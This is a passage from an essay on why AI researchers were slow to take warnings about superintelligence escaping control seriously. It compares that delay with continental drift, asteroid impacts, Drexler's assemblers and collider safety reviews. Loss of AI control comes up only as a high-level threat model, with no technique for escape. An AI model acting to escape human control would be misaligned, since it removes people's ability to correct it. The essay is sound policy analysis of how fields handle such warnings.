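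The official report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in October 2016. Its covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The council's technology committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

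The report also cited a survey in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Someone who believed that would probably not call human-level AI very unlikely by 2036. The committee mentioned the survey as an example of how to monitor expert opinion, but the letter's forecast was more confident than the survey supported.

AI Impacts' first anonymous survey, in 2016, found that researchers' private opinions were less dismissive than their associations' statements. The results came out later, so officials had to rely on the people who spoke for the field in public.

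Documents show that expert dismissal reached official advice, but it is less clear that this made policy worse. The committee argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, because the best preparation was to tackle existing safety and security problems and fund long-term research. AAAI, though sceptical, asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". The White House had held a workshop on safety and control that June.

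The committee's argument works well for research funding but less well for powers that a government would want mainly if it feared losing control of AI, such as the power to inspect the most capable systems during training or to halt their development, because these powers take years to design and pass into law. Asked about superintelligence that autumn, President Obama said that if it was coming over several decades, later generations could see it coming and figure it out. Leaving the problem to them was reasonable only if there were decades to prepare.

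In SSEC's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard wrote that underestimating AI had led the White House to make weak recommendations on transparency. Hibbard had argued for democratic control over AI in a 2002 book, and he had long wanted developers to disclose the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems.

The delay plausibly reduced the time to prepare, but probably only slightly in this case. A new administration took office three months later, and it might have ignored a much more alarming report too.

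### A small circle

Because mainstream researchers ignored AI risk, people from a few connected groups shaped the field. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and find that it was heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In 2014 the field consisted almost entirely of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes.

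AI safety research still gets its money from a small circle of funders. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, notes that nearly all the big funders of 2026 have been involved for a long time. The exception is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The researchers, however, have become more varied. Five of the nine safety papers at the main conferences in 2019 had links to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

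The more lasting damage may be the split between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on either subject and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

The divide is real, but less complete than the headline figure suggests. About half of the authors in the network, 2,328 out of 4,564, had used terms from both subjects. An author could do that without working with anyone from the other camp, but the overlap suggests that many researchers were at least reading both.

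Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep AI ethics and AI safety researchers apart. Ethics researchers object that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. The two camps also duplicate work. Ethics researchers study "transparency" and safety researchers study "interpretability", although both are trying to understand opaque models.

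Silva, on the ethics side of the dispute, argues that AI safety treats racism as a lesser problem. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But the method partly guarantees this result, because it put each paper into exactly one category and defined ethics to include discrimination. A paper on racial bias in a safety system could easily have counted as ethics. The complaint about company policy does not have this problem. Most AI companies' safety frameworks have thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

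The delay plausibly widened the split between AI ethics and AI safety, but it probably was not the main cause. If the mainstream had engaged in 2005, professors with no ties to effective altruism might have trained students who saw biased software and uncontrollable software as related failures. Critch and Krueger argue that they are related, since unfair or unaccountable systems could threaten human survival if they became powerful enough. But AI ethics grew out of studies of deployed products, such as face-recognition software that made more errors on darker-skinned women, and its researchers would probably have disliked speculation about the far future no matter who was doing it. The data on collaboration begin in 2020, so they cannot show how the split started.

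### The people who built the laboratories

While most researchers ignored the arguments, some people who believed them founded AI companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. He told Kruel in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Two of DeepMind's early investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, had supported the Singularity Institute. When Google bought the company in 2014, its founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology.

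OpenAI was founded in December 2015, partly in response. Earlier that year, Sam Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In an email to Elon Musk, later released in a lawsuit, he reasoned that nobody could stop people from building AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The non-profit said it would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

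Anthropic followed in 2021, after a group of OpenAI staff left over disagreements about how to develop AI safely. They included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had led the work on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Fear of AI and distrust of whoever was already building it therefore played a part in the founding of three of the leading laboratories.

The founders' stated motives are documented, but a noble purpose also helps with recruiting, and Altman and Musk had ordinary reasons for wanting to compete with Google. Any claim that earlier engagement by mainstream researchers would have changed who led the race is speculative. Universities might have set standards before companies had billions of dollars at stake, and founders might have felt less need to build AI themselves if they had trusted the rest of the field to take the danger seriously. But training large models became so expensive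 that companies would probably have taken the lead anyway.

### The case that little was lost

People who started working on AI risk in 2005 might well have prepared for the wrong kind of machine. AI researchers then knew planners, logical reasoners and small statistical models, and few expected neural networks trained on much of the internet. MIRI's experience suggests how easily this could happen. AI Impacts notes that MIRI's 2014 research agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, two years after deep learning's breakthrough, and the agenda was still the field's largest coherent programme in 2016.

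The philosopher Toby Ord, then at Bostrom's institute, turned this worry into a general argument in 2014. He wrote that people are "nearsighted with respect to time", so the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or whether it is the right one to worry about. Someone who works on it for ten years may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

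Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. If a group is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more effort. People trained earlier can use their training for longer, and recruiting one person can lead to many more. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. He also mentioned research that has to happen in stages, each building on the last, but he was least sure how many years early it would need to start.

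Ord was advising people who already cared about existential risk on how to use their time. His argument gives mainstream researchers a good excuse for not designing detailed safeguards in 2005, but a poor one for not discussing the problem or training anyone to work on it. He acknowledged that some early research might be needed to make the subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics. The table of researcher-years supports the same conclusion, because most of the gain from an early start came from the larger group that existed later.

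He also estimated from Müller and Bostrom's survey that most of the risk from AI was at least 25 to 35 years away, a long time to wait for a clearer view. After writing the essay, he added his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt's point that if the danger arrives sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so each early researcher will have mattered more. Some early research is therefore a sensible hedge, and forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress have strengthened the case for it.

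Earlier attention could also have done harm by speeding up the race, though the comparison so far has assumed it would not. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that some people respond to warnings about superintelligence by trying to build it. Silva cites Gebru and Torres, who argue that fear of catastrophe drives believers to develop AGI first. If a workshop on superintelligence had become famous in 2005, it might have led to a well-funded laboratory in 2006. But deep learning needed data and fast chips that did not yet exist, so such a laboratory might have achieved little for years.

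Safety techniques can also speed up AI development. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained on human preferences to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The same method helped turn language models into ChatGPT, which set off a surge of investment. An earlier start on learning from human preferences might have made that surge come sooner. Formal work on shutting down AI systems has no comparable commercial use, so starting it in 2005 would have carried much less risk of speeding up AI development.

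## How other fields have treated warnings from outsiders

Scientists in every field reject claims from outsiders, and most of those claims deserve to be rejected. AI researchers might therefore have been behaving as scientists normally do when they neglected AI risk, even if they were wrong to neglect it. Checking this requires choosing cases carefully, because a list of only the outsiders who turned out to be right would make any field look foolish.

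The four cases here ended differently. Geologists rejected the correct claim that continents move for about forty years. People who warned of asteroid impacts were laughed at before governments paid for sky surveys. A warning about self-replicating machines faded without harm, and physicists examined an alarm about particle colliders and found it baseless. Four hand-picked cases cannot show how often outsiders are right, but they show what a serious answer looks like and roughly what resources it requires.

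### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist who had been reading geology seriously for only a few months, proposed that the continents had once formed a single land mass and then moved apart. He pointed to matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of oceans, and to traces of ancient ice sheets in Australia, South Africa, India and South America, which made sense if those places had once lain together near the South Pole.

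Geologists argued about Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift throughout the 1920s rather than ignoring it, and the Americans were especially hostile. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes a 1926 symposium in New York at which many speakers were sarcastic to the point of insult. Historians often treat that meeting as the moment American geologists turned against drift. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this because Americans had already discussed drift extensively, and it argues that the papers given at the symposium were not good enough to justify rejecting the theory.

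In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes rejects the usual excuse for geologists who dismissed the idea that continents move, which is that nobody could explain what moved them. Several geologists proposed mechanisms, including Arthur Holmes, who suggested that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the Earth's mantle, which carry the continents along. Geologists now accept roughly that account.

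Oreskes attributes American geologists' rejection of drift to commitments they already held. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have started with his conclusion. They also had a very successful model of how the Earth's crust floats, which drift appeared to contradict. Finally, they relied on the present as a guide to the past. In 1933 two of them explained the matching fossils by proposing narrow land bridges that had risen and later sunk. The idea was popular, although the fossils were the only evidence for the bridges.

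Wegener's critics had real mistakes to point to. He thought Greenland was moving away from Europe at about two metres a year, roughly a hundred times too fast, and the forces he suggested were too weak. His main idea held up despite these errors, just as the early arguments about AI do not depend on Good's dates.

New data settled whether continents move. In the 1950s British geophysicists found from the magnetism of old rocks that they probably had. Others then predicted that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, and the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the floor should carry parallel stripes of opposite magnetism. By 1966, 36 years after Wegener's death, scientists had confirmed the stripes in data from sea-floor surveys of the kind the US Navy had been funding for military reasons.

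### Asteroid impacts

Fletcher Watson, a Harvard astronomer, wrote in 1941 about the danger of an asteroid a few miles wide hitting the Earth. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) lists other eminent scientists who gave similar warnings over the next two decades, with little effect. An engineering class at MIT planned a response to an incoming asteroid in the late 1960s, but nothing came of it.

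Interest grew around 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues argued that an asteroid had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. In July 1981 NASA held a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, where scientists compared the risk of impacts with that of other natural disasters. Chapman, who took part, says they reached essentially the same conclusions as Watson's generation. NASA meant to publish a report, but it never came out. Some people suspected that NASA was nervous about the subject, but Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, Gene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

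Resistance in the following years was more deliberate. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on the present danger of impacts, partly because they feared it would disrupt rational discussion of past extinctions. After an appeal they allowed a poster. *Science* would not send a later paper by the two men to reviewers, so they took it to *Nature*, which published it in 1994. Columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern. Chapman calls this reaction the "giggle factor".

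Some supporters made matters worse. At a 1992 workshop at Los Alamos, veterans of the American missile-defence programme proposed using its technology against small objects that burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. The organisers had kept reporters out, and the press wondered whether former Cold Warriors were looking for work. NASA's head of solar system exploration thought the subject competed with the basic research he preferred. NASA had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for better searches in 1992, but less than $500,000 remained when it awarded the money.

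Most of this resembles the history of AI risk. Chapman was one of the scientists whose papers editors rejected, so he is not a neutral source. But Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, also told Congress that ten years earlier there had been very little support for dealing with the hazard.

In July 1994, the fragments of a comet crashed into Jupiter, leaving black marks the size of the Earth that were visible through back-garden telescopes. Congress asked NASA for a search plan that same month. By 1998 NASA had adopted the goal of finding 90% of the potentially hazardous asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached roughly that level by about 2011. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) counts 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes. It also reports that, in a successful deflection test, a NASA spacecraft hit a small asteroid and shortened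 its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes.

NASA set its goal 57 years after Watson's warning, and no asteroid over a kilometre wide hit the Earth in that time. Chapman puts the chance of such an impact at about one in a thousand per century, so the chance of one during the delay was about 1 in 1,750.

The asteroid campaigners had two advantages over people worried about AI. They could calculate the odds of an impact by counting craters, and a comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 demonstrated the danger without harming anyone.

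### Drexler's assemblers

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "molecular assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules exactly where they were needed, and some of which could copy themselves. He warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth, so his book was also an early warning about AI.

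Eric Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist whom Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* had drawn into nanotechnology. Smalley argued in 2001 that a molecular assembler would need many tiny fingers to control each atom, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduces the four letters in which the two men argued about this.

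Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules and let them react, and enzymes already do chemistry without fingers. Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said that they work in water and cannot make steel or silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler described a factory with conveyors and positioning devices, where keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler was living in a "pretend world".

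Smalley's first objection, about fingers, was weak because it attacked a machine Drexler had not designed. Samuel made the same mistake when he told Wiener that a machine is not a genie. Smalley later asked which reactions would work reliably. This was a much better question, and Drexler could answer it only with theory because nobody had built the machine. A writer in The New Atlantis still maintained that no critic had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

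Smalley also feared that talk of danger would reduce public support for nanotechnology. Drexler accused him of trying to calm people by falsely claiming that molecular manufacturing was impossible, and asked for an independent scientific review. A committee of the US National Research Council examined the idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would achieve. It suggested funding experiments that might show whether the theory worked.

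Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a self-replicating assembler, and public alarm has faded without a decisive refutation. This case counts against the view that a detailed argument about a catastrophic machine always deserves a large research programme. In 1995 an observer could hardly have told Drexler's warning apart from the early arguments about AI, because both started from what physics seems to allow and described a machine that nobody knew how to make. Deep learning later gave the AI arguments a working technology to apply to.

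### Black holes at the collider

Physicists had some experience with doomsday questions. *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators* reports that an internal committee at Berkeley considered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator that began operating in 1974, could create a form of dense matter that would destroy the Earth. The committee judged the possibility remote and let the experiments go ahead.

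In 1999 Walter Wagner, who had trained as a physicist, wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then nearly ready at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a small black hole that would swallow the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in print, but mentioned that collisions might produce "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. *Scientific American* later recounted that the exchange set off a wave of newspaper stories about disaster.

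Brookhaven National Laboratory's director appointed a committee in July 1999, and the laboratory posted the committee's report that October, according to its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999).

The report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC*, examined each scenario in detail. Strangelets would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small pieces of it could survive for a while, a collision could make such a piece, and the piece had a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues explained why physicists thought each of these conditions unlikely. They also noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused about 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface, at energies similar to those of an earlier accelerator, without destroying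 the Moon.

They also considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Cosmic rays have made about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us, and RHIC would make about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. The ratio of RHIC's collisions to those made by cosmic rays gives a chance of at most about 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>.

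That last calculation had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Nature* in 2005. If such a disaster had reached us, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They used the ages of planets to work out a limit that avoids this problem, and still found that such disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. An outsider to particle physics had helped correct the physicists' argument without overturning their conclusion.

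The same fears followed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A 2003 study found no danger. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) updated it in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* and calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes of collisions. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the planet, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed this in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assuming the worst at each uncertain step. Dense stars called white dwarfs would stop even the fast black holes, and these stars have lasted far too long for such black holes to be dangerous.

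Opponents complained that physicists' reasons for calling colliders safe kept changing. Science 2.0, a science blog, noted that physicists said in 1999 that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate at once, and in 2008 that evidence from stars proved colliders safe. Physicists had found weaknesses in each argument and replaced it with a better one, though the changes look bad.

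A more serious complaint is that an expert who calculates a tiny risk may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. A second, independent argument that is just as reliable reduces the risk added by possible flaws to about one in a billion, because both arguments would have to fail. CERN was therefore right to keep adding arguments after it had one that seemed good enough.

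### How unusual AI was

| Claim | First clear statement | First substantial answer from a group of experts | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continents move | 1912 | 1920s | Magnetic surveys of the sea floor, 1966 |
| Asteroids threaten civilisation | 1941 | 1981, unpublished; 1992 | Crater counts, telescopes and the 1994 comet |
| Self-replicating nanomachines could run wild | 1986 | 2006 | Not settled, but nobody has built one |
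| Colliders could destroy the Earth | 1999, for RHIC | 1999 | Calculation, cosmic rays and old stars |
| Superintelligence could escape control | 1951 | 2009, with almost no reasons | Not settled |

The delay in AI was not unusually long. Planetary scientists took 40 years to hold a proper meeting about asteroids, though theirs was the easier problem. AI researchers stand out more for how little they wrote down about their objections. American geologists were wrong about Wegener, but they published their objections, and Smalley's letters show where he and Drexler disagreed. Samuel's short reply and the 2009 AAAI panel's summary gave later readers much less to check.

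Physicists answered in three months partly because Brookhaven was about to switch on a particular machine, its director was responsible for that machine, and established theory covered most of the question. In 1990 no AI laboratory was about to switch on anything that could threaten humanity, and nobody was responsible for the field as a whole, so AI researchers could put off the question for a very long time.

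### Studies of resistance to new ideas

In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber collected historical examples of scientists resisting discoveries because of their existing theories, their ideas about method, their religion, and the discoverer's low standing or outside profession. In one case, a committee rejected a paper by the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh after his name had somehow come off it, then found merit in it after learning he was the author. Because Barber chose cases in which the discoverer was right, he could not say how often the same habits protect a field from nonsense.

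Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids this problem. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), they randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 expert reviewers, who did not know whose work they were reading. Each reviewer scored 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. The team measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, and a rise of one standard deviation in a proposal's novelty lowered its ranking by about four or five percentile points. Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own speciality.

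The low marks might have been fair, since new ideas often fail and the study did not follow the proposals to see which would have worked. *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, offers some evidence on what happens to novel work later. It examined more than 600,000 papers from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. About one in nine did. The most novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and in the first few years they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited. Over fifteen years, however, they were more likely to be among the 1% most cited, with much of the later recognition coming from other fields. The study covered only published papers, so it offers no evidence about ideas that were never published.

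Senior scientists can discourage newcomers without meaning to. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active, and compared their specialities with similar ones whose leaders lived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the speciality. Other scientists, many of them new to the subject, published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Few of the scientists who died had edited journals or sat on grant committees, so most had not been in a position to reject rivals' papers or grant applications. Outsiders seem to have stayed out because they did not want to challenge a famous person in that person's own speciality.

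These studies suggest that the usual ways a field judges work, including peer review, early citations and the opinions of respected leaders, are biased against unfamiliar ideas from outside. If so, AI researchers would have needed to go beyond those methods to notice the early arguments about risk. However, none of the studies measured whether an idea was true, and none was about warnings.

### Practices that might catch a missed warning

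The RHIC report is the best model for a commissioned written reply. Four physicists worked on it for about three months, which is at most one person-year. A field of 10,000 researchers could commission ten such replies a year using 0.1% of its time. Most of the replies would conclude that there was nothing to worry about, and that would be fine, because later readers could check whether the reasons still held.

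Choosing who writes the reply is harder. Wilczek, whose letter had helped start the scare, was one of the four people who wrote the RHIC reply, and most of the people who assessed the LHC worked at CERN. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, observes that every potential expert witness had a personal stake in the answer. Lawsuits did not help, because no court ruled on the science. CERN asked a second panel to check the 2008 report. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed it, but this panel also reported to CERN's council. A field would do better to pay at least one capable critic to look for flaws in its reply, as in the adversarial collaborations on AI risk.

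Replies can also spread alarm. Wilczek's reply mentioned strangelets as well as black holes, and far more people heard of strangelets as a result. The harm was tolerable in this case, because RHIC still started up the next year.

Small exploratory grants suit claims that nobody can yet settle by argument alone. In 1990 the US National Science Foundation began letting its staff award such grants without outside reviewers, which avoids the reviewers' dislike of novelty. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander judged the scheme a success in a 2013 evaluation, but found that staff spent well under 1% of their budgets on it when the rules allowed 5%. Asteroid hunters relied heavily on private money. As late as 1998, NASA paid only a quarter of the costs of Spacewatch, one of the main search telescopes, and private donors covered most of the rest. In AI, the Future of Life Institute gave about $7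 million to 37 projects in 2015. Mainstream funders could have done this on a smaller scale twenty years earlier for a tiny share of their budgets.

With a standing review, a field keeps examining a question after first answering it. Physicists returned to collider safety in 2003 and 2008. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) extended the analysis to a more powerful collider that nobody has built.

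In March 1998, some astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028. The warning made headlines around the world, and they withdrew it a day later. Chapman thought the episode damaged their credibility, though governments had spent nothing on it. ESA now keeps a public list of every known object with any chance of hitting the Earth, which had 2,221 entries in December 2026. ESA added one asteroid in late November because it might hit in 2045, and the estimated probability of an impact was already falling by the end of the month. Hardly anybody panicked, since people expect most of the listed objects to miss.

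AI has no such list of open warnings that gives the reasons for doubting each one and the evidence that would justify reconsidering it. It does now have the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio has chaired since the first edition in 2025, and Stanford's AI100 study, which publishes a report every few years.

Anonymous surveys are the easiest of these practices to carry out, and AI has tried them more thoroughly than any other field. The AI Impacts surveys revealed private worry that the field's associations had not expressed, but they began only in 2016, and their results don't show whether an answer of 5% was a considered estimate or a polite guess. A better survey would include questions about whether respondents have read the argument and which step they think fails. If most have not read it, or if those who have cannot agree on the faulty step, the field has good grounds to commission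 a written reply.
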